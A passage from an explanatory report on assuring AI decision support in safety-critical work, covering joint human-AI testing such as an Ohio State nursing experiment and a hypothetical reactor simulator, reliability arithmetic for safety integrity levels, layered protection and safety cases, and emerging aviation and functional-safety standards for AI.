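| 950 cases with right advice | 95 | 47.5 |
| 50 cases with wrong advice | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 67.5 |

The AI reduces errors by about a third overall, but quadruples them in the 50 cases where it misleads the operator. In the reactor plant, those could be the cases with contaminated raw material, where an error may overheat the vessel, while most other errors only lower the yield. If an error in a misleading case is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as an error elsewhere, the plant is worse off with the AI.

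The example also assumes that all the cases are equally hard for an operator working alone, but people may be good at exactly the cases the AI gets wrong. If the operator alone would err in only 2% of the misleading cases, the break-even point falls from one wrong answer in seven to about one in nine. A test therefore has to measure how well operators do on the same cases without the AI, rather than rely on a general error rate.

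### The nursing experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University found this pattern in a patient-monitoring experiment, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. Their article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes it. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good participants gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

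Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of the display: no AI, an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both together.

Participants distinguished emergency patients from other patients 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Suppose, with invented ratings, that participants without AI rated their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss would remove it. A 120% loss would reverse it, so participants would worry more about the patients who are safe.

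The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it. When participants saw its misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. They don't think laziness was the cause, because their further analysis did not suggest that participants had consciously left the decision to the AI.

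Adding explanatory annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the wrong prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent bar might have had less influence, so the result applies more to this kind of display than to explanations in general.

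The researchers conclude that an evaluation should, at minimum, measure the performance of people and AI together and cover a range of challenging cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. They also warn against fixing each discovered failure with a software patch and calling the system safe, because no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce new ones. They would put more effort into helping people notice and recover from errors.

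### How far the result carries

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects against bad advice. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and AI Frontiers reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from an AI's mistake. The participants only had a screen and gave a rating instead of acting, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient, ask a colleague or come back in ten minutes.

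Ten cases also leave little time to learn where a tool is weak. After using it for a year, someone might discount its predictions for certain patients or trust it even more. Because the researchers chose cases to cover the AI's good and bad performance, the results show how people respond to misleading predictions but not how often they will see them. The researchers also have an interest in the method, since they developed it and the university offers it for licensing.

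Work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows one way to address the objection about students. The NRC ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. A hospital could similarly use students to find the displays and cases that cause trouble, then use its scarce experienced staff to confirm the worst of them.

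### A test for the reactor plant

Morey and Rayo's method, Joint Activity Testing, makes the work progressively harder and plots the joint performance of the operator and the AI against difficulty to find where it collapses. In their own summary, Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, they say the method should also help predict how a system will respond to untested situations. That is plausible where performance declines gradually, but the graph would not show a sudden collapse just beyond the hardest tested case.

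The reactor plant could run a version of this in a simulator with 12 cases and 20 operators. The easy cases might have familiar raw material and steady cooling, and the hard ones two disturbances at once. In the misleading ones, the usual instruments look normal although the material contains an impurity. For each case, engineers prepare three pieces of advice. If the reactor needs 178 °C, these could be:

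- right: 178 °C
- slightly wrong: 180 °C
- badly wrong: 185 °C

The wrong advice should resemble errors the AI has made or could make, and should appear with the same confident display as the right advice. Operators would reject an obviously absurd temperature too easily. Each operator works through three cases alone, three with right advice, three with slightly wrong advice and three with badly wrong advice. The engineers rotate the cases so that five operators handle each case under each condition. They then run the simulator with no operator and apply the AI's unaltered set-points to get the result for the AI alone.

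This produces 60 results for each condition. With the error rates from the earlier example, the engineers would expect about 6 errors without advice, 3 with right advice and 24 with badly wrong advice. The increase from 6 to 24 is much too large to be due to chance, so a test of this size can reveal a serious danger. It cannot establish a modest benefit, because chance could easily explain the drop from 6 to 3.

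Operators will also catch more errors in this test than they would at work, because six of the nine pieces of advice each operator sees are wrong and they will soon stop trusting the AI. Adding 51 routine cases with correct advice would reduce the share of wrong advice to one in ten, but each operator would need several more hours in the simulator.

Before the test, the plant should decide which results would stop the project. For example, it could stop if operators do clearly worse with the AI than without it in any dangerous case. The engineers could then have operators enter their own set-point before they see the AI's, and run the test again with new cases. The plant should publish the result for every case and condition, along with the average.

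### Workload, awareness and faults in the simulator

An operator who chose the right temperature may still have come close to choosing the wrong one, and the result alone wouldn't show this. Simulator trials for cockpits and control rooms therefore also measure workload, situation awareness (understanding what is happening and what will happen next) and how operators respond to faults that trainers introduce.

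The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index. After a run, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. A low score is good if the AI has removed tedious work, but it could also mean that the operator has stopped checking the AI's output.

Researchers measure situation awareness in two main ways. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own understanding after the run. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the trainer freezes the simulator, blanks the screens and asks questions. The reactor's operator might have to give the current temperature, say whether it is rising and estimate when it will reach the alarm at 190 °C. SAGAT interrupts the work, but it can identify an operator who wrongly feels well informed. A plant should use both, because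 an operator who is confident but answers poorly is most likely to let a bad set-point through.

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) used both measures in a nuclear simulator, though not to test AI advice. Its 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in teams of two or three on a steam generator tube leak. The researchers also recorded pupil size and skin electrical activity. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) collected workload and SART ratings for a nuclear plant where one operator controls two or more reactors, so awareness of each reactor matters a great deal.

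Eye trackers and similar equipment are hard to use on a normal shift. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, therefore looked for signs of trouble in data that a plant's control system already records, such as how many alarms an operator acknowledges and how long they take to switch a valve to manual. Their 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest, the cooling failed and a flood of alarms followed. The volunteers had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes it would take a field worker to repair the cooling.

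The volunteers formed four groups. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had alarms that filtered out less important messages, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had an AI adviser as well. Comparing the first two groups tests only conventional software, but it shows why a test needs hard cases. Filtering the alarms made no significant difference to the error rate for the two easier faults, but in the alarm flood the group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors. Amazu and colleagues ran 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result needs to be repeated with working operators.

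### What air traffic and grid studies have tested

Recent studies in control rooms have mostly tested one part of the pair or one kind of case. In air traffic control, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two computer agents through a version of the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, the UK's main air traffic service. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths with an optimisation algorithm. Neither is a neural network. Instructors watched each agent handle three 30-minute exercises, and an assessor gave the final grades:

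| Agent and date of test | Areas that met the standard | Areas that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The assessor recorded safety failures even though, according to the comments on both agents, aircraft never came closer than the rules allow. A test that counted only lost separations would therefore have given both agents a perfect score. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. The assessor noted that Hawk failed to ensure this six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

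Human instructors can also grade with reasonable consistency. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees or agents, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same instructors could grade a controller working with an agent, but Carvell and colleagues tested the agents alone and left communication and human factors for later. *AIRHILT* (2025) offers a simulator for testing pilots and controllers working with AI assistance. It has six types of conflict, three near airports and three en route, and researchers can vary the visibility, noise and traffic in each.

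TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of Germany's, uses an AI called GridOptions to suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. The tool shows several options with evidence for and against each, and the operator decides. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it.

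The operators did 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked for help only on the last tasks, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated its workload at 0 and its usability at 92. The researchers had picked two of those three for doing especially well on the tasks.

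These are good results for a usability study, but they don't show that GridOptions improves the operators' decisions, because nobody did the tasks without it. Viebahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they included no situation in which the AI gave a poorer solution. So the study cannot show whether the operators would notice one, which is what a safety assessor most needs to know. Two of the five researchers work for TenneT.

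In a follow-up study, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) had TenneT's operators think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, the operators had plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, while after a sudden outage they knew what was wrong but had to act at once. A joint test could include both situations and give the operator the same bad recommendation in each, since an operator who rejects it the day before may accept it with five minutes left.

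The European project AI4REALNET has planned a test for power grids, railways and air traffic that is closer to a full joint test. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the plan contains 12 scenarios and 62 measures, covering operators' trust and workload as well as the AI's reliability. Software agents imitate failures and cyberattacks during the test runs.

### Testing the triggers with people present

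Engineers can check on a workbench that a trigger fires at 187 °C, but they also need to know what the operator does next. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a transfer of control between a person and a machine can go wrong. The machine may monitor the wrong trigger, request help too late, or stop monitoring before the transfer is complete. The person may take over without understanding the state of the process, or start to take over but not finish.

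Mascherona and colleagues cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US nuclear station with conventional controls. Staff did not properly complete the switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod, so the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

A list of this kind becomes a test plan when trainers turn each failure into an event in the simulator:

| Event | In the reactor simulator | What to measure |
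|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The impurity reading sticks at 0% while the impurity rises to 3% | Whether another trigger fires and whether the operator doubts the reading |
| Silent AI error | The AI sets 183 °C for a material that needs 178 °C, and no trigger fires | How many operators notice, and when |
| False trip | The AI loses control although its set-point was right | Whether the operator makes things worse, and how they treat the next trigger |
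| Several handovers at once | Ten reactors receive the same contaminated material | Which reactors the operator saves, and in what order |
| Unready operator | A trigger fires while the operator is dealing with a phone call | Whether the automatic fallback starts on time |

The trainers should tell operators that faults may occur, but not which or when. The trainers record the time of each step of the handover and compare the slowest crews' times with the plant's time budget. At the end of each run, they also check that the operator and the supervisor agree on who has control, and that the display shows the same.

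Silent errors need particular care because the simulated reactor may stay within its limits by luck. An operator who never noticed the 183 °C set-point then gets the same result as one who noticed it and judged that there was time to wait. Freezing the simulator and asking the operator about the set-point shows whether they had noticed it.

When several handovers happen at once, the order of the operator's actions matters as much as their speed. By the earlier calculation, one operator who treats ten reactors one at a time can save only two. If crews in the simulator work this way even though the display has a command that lowers all ten set-points together, the plant needs to make that command easier to find or have the system issue it automatically.

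False trips are the hardest event to reproduce in a simulator. The monitor with the middle threshold produced about 80 false trips a year and 7.6 true ones. To face a real fault in the same frame of mind as at work, an operator would first have to sit through about ten false trips, which would take more than a month in the plant. Compressing them into a one-day simulator session would probably annoy the operator in a different way.

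### What a simulator leaves out

People in a simulator expect something to happen, whereas a reactor operator on a quiet night shift does not, and may barely be watching after several hours. The airline pilots in Casner's study responded more slowly when they did not expect an emergency.

Simulator tests also miss habits that take months to form. At one proposal every ten minutes, an operator would need about 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts, to accept four hundred sound proposals in a row. No plant can spare every operator for that long, and researchers can hardly keep volunteers in a simulator for a year. Simulator results therefore probably overstate how alert operators will be on the job.

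The AI may also perform differently outside the test. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in bedside nursing, found that performance during development did not reliably predict performance in use. It cites research that found clinical benefit depended more on usability and fit with daily work than on the algorithm's accuracy.

### Running unseen, then advising, then acting

Staged introduction addresses part of this problem by giving the AI more influence only as evidence from real work accumulates. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review, recommends this approach under human supervision, but describes much of the evidence on AI in nursing as short-term or based on prototypes. Staging is therefore a sensible precaution that still lacks strong proof.

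At first, the AI runs in shadow mode, in which operators don't see its proposals. At one proposal every ten minutes, the reactor's AI produces about 12,000 in three months of operation. Engineers examine those that differ from the operator's set-point by more than 3 °C, plus a random sample of the rest, and estimate *w*, the share of wrong proposals under the plant's own conditions. They also record how operators perform without the AI, which they can't do once everyone uses it. They cannot learn from shadow mode how operators respond to the proposals.

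The AI then begins to advise. The plant could give it to its five crews in random order, one crew every two months, so that crews still working without it provide a comparison for eight months. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, suggests tracking response times, workload, the number of alerts and how often staff override the AI, along with patient outcomes. In the plant, a steady fall in overrides could mean the AI is improving or operators have stopped checking its advice.

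To tell these apart, the plant can occasionally insert a wrong proposal. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. If a reactor operator accepts an inserted proposal of 185 °C, the software blocks it and tells them at once. One insertion a week gives about 50 results a year, under the conditions of real shifts, including boredom. Operators should know about these tests, and they must treat every suspicious proposal as genuine, because it may be.

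When the AI starts to act without approval, the operator's task changes from judging a proposal to noticing a bad action, so good results from the advisory stage no longer apply. The crews need a new round of simulator tests before that change. The plant could then let the AI control one reactor between 179 and 181 °C, with an extra operator on shift, and widen the range to 178–185 °C only if handovers stay within the time budget. If handovers take longer, the AI goes back to advising.

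Even this takes months, while complacency and loss of skill may develop over years. A crew that catches nine of ten inserted errors in its first year may catch only six in its third. The insertions and the drills without AI therefore have to continue as long as the plant relies on the operators to catch the AI's mistakes.

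## Estimating rare failures and writing the safety case

A simulator study with twenty operators can reveal a mistake that happens in four cases out of ten, but not a failure that happens once in ten years. Engineers still have to show that rare failures will not cause too many accidents. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

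### A tolerable accident rate

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly, such as a trip that cuts off a reactor's feed. The analysis starts from a tolerable accident rate. Suppose this is one burst vessel in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. If the reactor becomes dangerously hot once in ten years, the protective equipment may fail on no more than one in 1,000 of those occasions, because 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Engineers call each occasion a demand, and the share of demands on which the protective equipment fails is its probability of failure on demand.

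IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that faces a demand at most once a year, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand. For equipment that faces more frequent demands or works continuously, it depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
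|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The reactor's protection would have to work at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Reaching a level requires both a good failure record and compliance with the standard's rules for specifying, designing and testing the equipment, which become stricter at higher levels. The standard's 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

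Meeting the target may not be enough. Mascherona and colleagues explain that British law also requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If a second thermometer would make the reactor noticeably safer at little cost, the plant should install it even if the calculated accident rate is already below 0.0001. A risk can be ALARP and still be high, so a nuclear plant normally has to meet numerical limits as well.

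### How many tests a small probability needs

If a device fails on a share *p* of demands, and the demands are independent, it survives *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure probability that is still plausible after *n* successes, at 95% confidence, engineers set this expression equal to 0.05. For small values of *p*, the solution is

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule works for failures over time.

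| Claim | Failure-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| Fails less than once in ten years | 30 years |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

One failure during the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the 1-in-1,000 claim would then need about 4,700 demands. Aviation authorities limit catastrophic equipment failures to roughly one per billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 100 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

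The reactor's AI makes a proposal every ten minutes, or 3,000 in about three weeks. These count for far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because consecutive proposals come from nearly identical conditions. The tests also have to contain difficult conditions in the same proportions as real use, and three weeks may not include a single contaminated batch of raw material. A simulator can produce thousands of contaminated batches, but only with impurities that the engineers have thought of.

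The same calculation applies to conventional software. In 1993 two pairs of researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, argued that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for any software. With conventional software, engineers can also gather evidence by tracing each requirement through the design to the finished code.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a companion to its route map, explains why this evidence is weaker for a learned component. British nuclear operators normally justify a computer-based safety system by showing that its developers followed good practice at every stage and by having it assessed independently. Good practice for AI is unsettled, and independent assessors can often do little more than test the finished model. The model's outputs may change erratically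 between similar inputs, so correct answers at 180 and 182 °C are poor evidence that it will be correct at 181 °C. Retraining the model to correct one error can change its behaviour on every other input, so much of the testing has to be repeated.

### What a protective layer buys

Suppose the AI fails dangerously once in ten years and the protection system fails on 1% of demands. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years. Three hundred failure-free demands would support the 1% figure. Showing that the AI alone fails dangerously only once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years of failure-free operation.

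A rate of 0.001 a year is still ten times the plant's target. The plant could add a relief valve that opens when the pressure in the vessel gets too high. If the valve fails one time in ten when it is needed, the accident rate falls to 0.0001 a year.

These multiplications are valid only if the layers fail independently. If 5% of the AI's dangerous failures also disable the protection system, the accident rate before counting the relief valve is

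0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006 a year,

six times the original 0.001. With the relief valve, it is about 0.0006, six times the target.

A shared sensor is the most obvious way for this to happen, but it can also happen with separate sensors. An impurity missing from the AI's training records could mislead the AI and also leave a crust on the protection system's thermometer, making it respond too slowly. A technician could also calibrate both systems' thermometers against the same faulty instrument.

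| Change to the reactor plant | Accidents per year, without the relief valve |
|---|---|
| None: 5% shared faults, protection fails on 1% of demands | 0.0060 |
| Protection fails on only 0.1% of demands | 0.0051 |
| Shared faults fall to 1% | 0.0020 |
| Both improvements | 0.0011 |

Making the protection system ten times more reliable barely helps while shared faults cause most of the accidents. The plant would gain more by moving a thermometer or changing the calibration procedure. However, engineers rarely have enough failures to measure what percentage are shared. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method to estimate a similar percentage for duplicated equipment, but the result depends heavily on judgement.

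### Whether the operator counts as a layer

Process engineers commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to about one alarm in ten, as long as the alarm is independent of the fault, the response is simple and there is enough time. The same failure rate may not apply to an operator who approves the AI's proposals, so using it to estimate that accidents will be ten times rarer could understate the risk.

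But an operator who sees the AI's advice is rarely independent of it. If operators also err in 40% of the cases where the advice is wrong, as in the joint-testing example, requiring their approval reduces accidents only by a factor of 2.5.

Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", to take responsibility for AI errors that may be hard to identify. A company may introduce the AI so it can employ less skilled operators, who will find its errors harder to spot.

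The operator's response to the alarm at 190 °C is easier to justify as a layer of protection. If the alarm has its own thermometer, the operator can notice the problem and lower the set-point without the AI. The safety case should credit this response only if the temperature rises slowly enough for the operator to act in time.

The AI can also undermine the credit that the plant's existing safety case gives to the operator. Suppose the safety case is based on operators missing one in ten alarms for a failed cooling pump. If they lose practice because of the AI and start to miss one in five, accidents from pump failures will double, even though the AI has nothing to do with the pump.

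### Whether anyone can quantify an AI's failures

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said in 2024 that no method could quantify an AI component's failure probability, and that this made it difficult to trust one to perform a function "with any level of integrity". A plant that followed this reasoning could not claim even SIL 1 for its AI.

The regulators suggest that integrity may have to come from the design of the whole system, including conventional limits on the AI's inputs and outputs. Where the AI's behaviour remains uncertain, the consequences of failure should be tolerable, or another independent system should be reliable enough to manage them. The regulators also suggest comparing the AI with existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, and adding protection where those standards cannot apply. The paper presents these points as considerations, not requirements.

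The statement is too broad if taken literally. Developers routinely measure error rates for AI systems, and 300 representative trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Adelard points out that an AI's failures are in principle systematic, because particular inputs cause them. But nobody can list those inputs, so it is more practical to treat the failures as random. Engineers can then estimate the failure rate statistically, provided that the test inputs represent those in service.

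Yi Dong, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed a method for doing this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022). It divides the possible inputs into small groups, estimates how often each group occurs in use and how often the AI errs in it, and adds up the products. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reactor's AI errs on 0.01% of ordinary batches, which make up 99% of the total, and on 20% of contaminated ones, which make up the other 1%. Its overall error rate is

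0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0021.

If contaminated batches make up 2% of the total, the error rate nearly doubles to about 0.0041. The result depends almost entirely on how often the rare condition occurs, which is usually the least certain figure. With camera images, the number of groups is also very large. The regulators' statement is therefore strongest for rare failures and changing conditions, which matter most to a safety function.

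Being unable to quantify an AI's failures does not rule out using it. In discussions with nuclear companies and other regulators, the British nuclear regulator (ONR) considered two proposals to use AI to classify images. It found no fundamental reason why they would be incompatible with existing regulation (*Regulatory sandboxing*, 2026). This is not a formal regulatory position, and the discussions covered only one class of AI. ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty in the short term, if the risk remains tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It suggests that extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until the plant's operator understands the risks better.

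### Adelard's staged programme

In its route map, Adelard proposes that the nuclear industry begin with simple, less critical AI systems and use the experience to assess more demanding ones. It describes four stages:

| Stage | Example | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | The AI's failures cannot interfere with safety functions |
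| Safety-related, but other equipment can contain it | Controlling an output within hard limits | Monitors and limits will very probably stop a dangerous failure |
| Safety-related and hard to contain | An autonomous system with a safe state, where a simpler model can veto its outputs | The failures that monitors miss are tolerable |
| Safety-critical, under tight restrictions | A critical function where people must supervise the AI effectively | The AI's benefits justify the remaining risk, which is ALARP |

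The reactor's set-point AI belongs in the second row if a conventional limiter confines it and the protection system can handle its errors. An AI that decided when to trip the reactor could also belong there if it had a conventional trip as a backup, but it would need some proven reliability of its own because each false trip stops production.

The route map also divides the research into three phases. Over one to two years, researchers would identify what is missing from current methods. Within one to five years, regulators could accept the first AI components for uses that need only low integrity. Within three to ten years, operators might be able to justify AI in control rooms. Adelard judged in March 2026 that the industry was still early in the first phase. It expects the timing to depend on how much the industry wants AI and how fast the research progresses.

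Starting with low-risk systems produces operating experience, but that experience may not apply to riskier ones. Ten years of good maintenance predictions would be weak evidence of how well an AI chooses reactor temperatures. The early stages are probably more useful for teaching engineers and regulators how to write and judge a safety case than for proving that later systems are reliable.

### What an explanation adds

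If an AI could explain its outputs, engineers could check its reasoning, which might seem to avoid the problem of testing. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examined this idea with regulators, nuclear operators and technology companies. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants spent two workshops working through a mock safety case for a hypothetical AI that looks for anomalies in a nuclear station's live data.

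The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* concludes that explainability helps support a safety case, but explainability alone is not enough where failure could have serious safety consequences. It calls for AI systems to provide quantifiable justifications that an auditor can check, and for several layers of protection even then. It also calls for well-governed data that represent the conditions of use, not just large amounts of data.

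Their hardest case was an AI whose output would justify running a station closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News reports that participants emphasised diverse and redundant barriers here. One option was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model. In the reactor plant, a conventional program could calculate how much heat the reaction should produce at the proposed temperature and reject the proposal if the cooling could not remove that heat. This check would be useful even if the AI gave no explanation, but it would miss the effect of an impurity that the physical model also left out.

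The findings are expert judgement, not experimental results. About 30 people attended the workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*. But Adelard similarly argues that an explanation is useful only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current methods do not meet this standard. In the nursing experiment, adding annotations to predictions made no significant difference either.

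### A safety case for the reactor's AI

Adelard suggests three arguments that a safety case can use: the system tolerates the AI's failures, other components stop those failures from causing accidents, or the AI prevents larger risks than it creates. The case below relies mainly on the second. It covers the AI from the opening example, where the operator must approve the AI's proposals, with a conventional limiter and a relief valve added. All the figures are invented.

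The main claim is that, with the AI in use, overheating will burst the vessel no more than once in 10,000 years.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can affect the reactor only through set-points between 178 and 185 °C | The limiter rejects everything else, and the AI has no connection to the protection system | Inspection of the wiring, and tests with proposals outside the range | A later upgrade could create another connection |
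| Wrong proposals make the reactor dangerously hot at most 0.1 times a year | This range is dangerous only with an unusual batch of raw material, and the calculation assumes that the AI gets every such batch wrong | Laboratory heating tests, and records with one unusual batch in 48 years of reactor operation | A new supplier could make unusual batches more common |
| The protection system fails on at most 1% of demands | It is a simple trip with a fixed limit, built to IEC 61508 | 300 failure-free tests, pooled from identical systems | Tests in clean vessels may not represent a dirty one |
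| The relief valve fails on at most 10% of demands | It is mechanical and needs no power or software | Inspections and 30 failure-free tests | Product could block the valve between inspections |
| No single fault defeats more than one of these defences | They have separate sensors and power supplies, and different technicians calibrate them | A search for shared causes, and tests with crusted thermometers | Nobody can list every shared cause |
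| The remaining risk is ALARP | The plant has adopted every reasonable improvement | A comparison of each rejected improvement's cost with the risk it would remove | The benefits of using the AI may be smaller than expected |

The safety case assumes that the AI fails whenever a failure would be dangerous, so it requires an estimate of how often unusual batches occur, not of the AI's failure probability. The plant can count unusual batches. With one in 48 years, the 95% upper bound on their frequency is 4.7 / 48, or just under 0.1 a year.

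The last claim needs separate evidence that the AI is worth having. Adelard observes that even a random number generator could be acceptable if every output within its limits were safe. Removing the AI would also reduce the risk, so the plant must show that the lost yield would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. It could measure the yield by running the AI in shadow mode alongside the plant's fixed schedule of set-points.

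The calculated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, which meets the target with no margin. If even 1% of unusual batches also disabled the protection system, the rate would double, so an assessor should reject this version. If the plant installed a protection system that failed on only 0.1% of demands, it could meet the target even if up to about 0.9% of unusual batches also disabled that system. The plant would need 3,000 failure-free tests instead of 300, and good evidence that shared faults are that rare.

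The calculation does not include the operators. If they reject some of the dangerous proposals, the reactor will be safer than the case claims, but the plant does not have to prove how often they do. The plant still has to test operators working with the AI, because the AI might make them worse at handling other emergencies.

Doubt about the argument also belongs in the calculation. Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 2007 how to include it. If engineers are 99% confident that a device fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands, and know nothing about how bad it could be if they are wrong, the most cautious estimate of its failure probability is

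0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011.

The 1% doubt about the argument adds ten times as much to the estimated failure probability as the failures the engineers expected. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the device always fails if the argument is wrong, which is unlikely for a device that has passed many tests. But it shows that claiming a very small failure probability requires very high confidence in the argument behind it.

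Once the AI is in use, operating records can contradict the safety case. If unusual batches really arrive 0.1 times a year, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 1 in 200. If two do arrive in a year, the plant should therefore withdraw the AI until it has revised the figure, even if the protection system handled both. The plant should do the same if a routine test shows that both thermometers are wrong in the same direction.

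### The standards in preparation

Engineers currently have to combine older standards for conventional equipment with general guidance on AI. Two new documents, one for aviation and one for functional safety in general, should reduce the need for this, but the main parts of both were still in preparation in 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the aviation document together, so it has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. It will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems and ground equipment that use machine learning. The project grew out of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which set out what such a standard would need. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025.

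The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans a report on human factors for the same date. Supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by 30 June 2027, so a company that wants to certify an AI trained by trial and error will probably have to wait longer for guidance.

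ISO/IEC TS 22440 will apply across industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design or check safety functions. The reactor's trip is a conventional safety function that protects against an AI's errors, but an AI that decided when to trip would be part of the safety function. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also covers how security threats could affect an AI system's safety. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, so it will supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it.

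Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the series is ready, engineers can use ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report of the same title, which covers the same three uses and describes risk factors and methods. It gives guidance rather than the requirements that the new specification will set.
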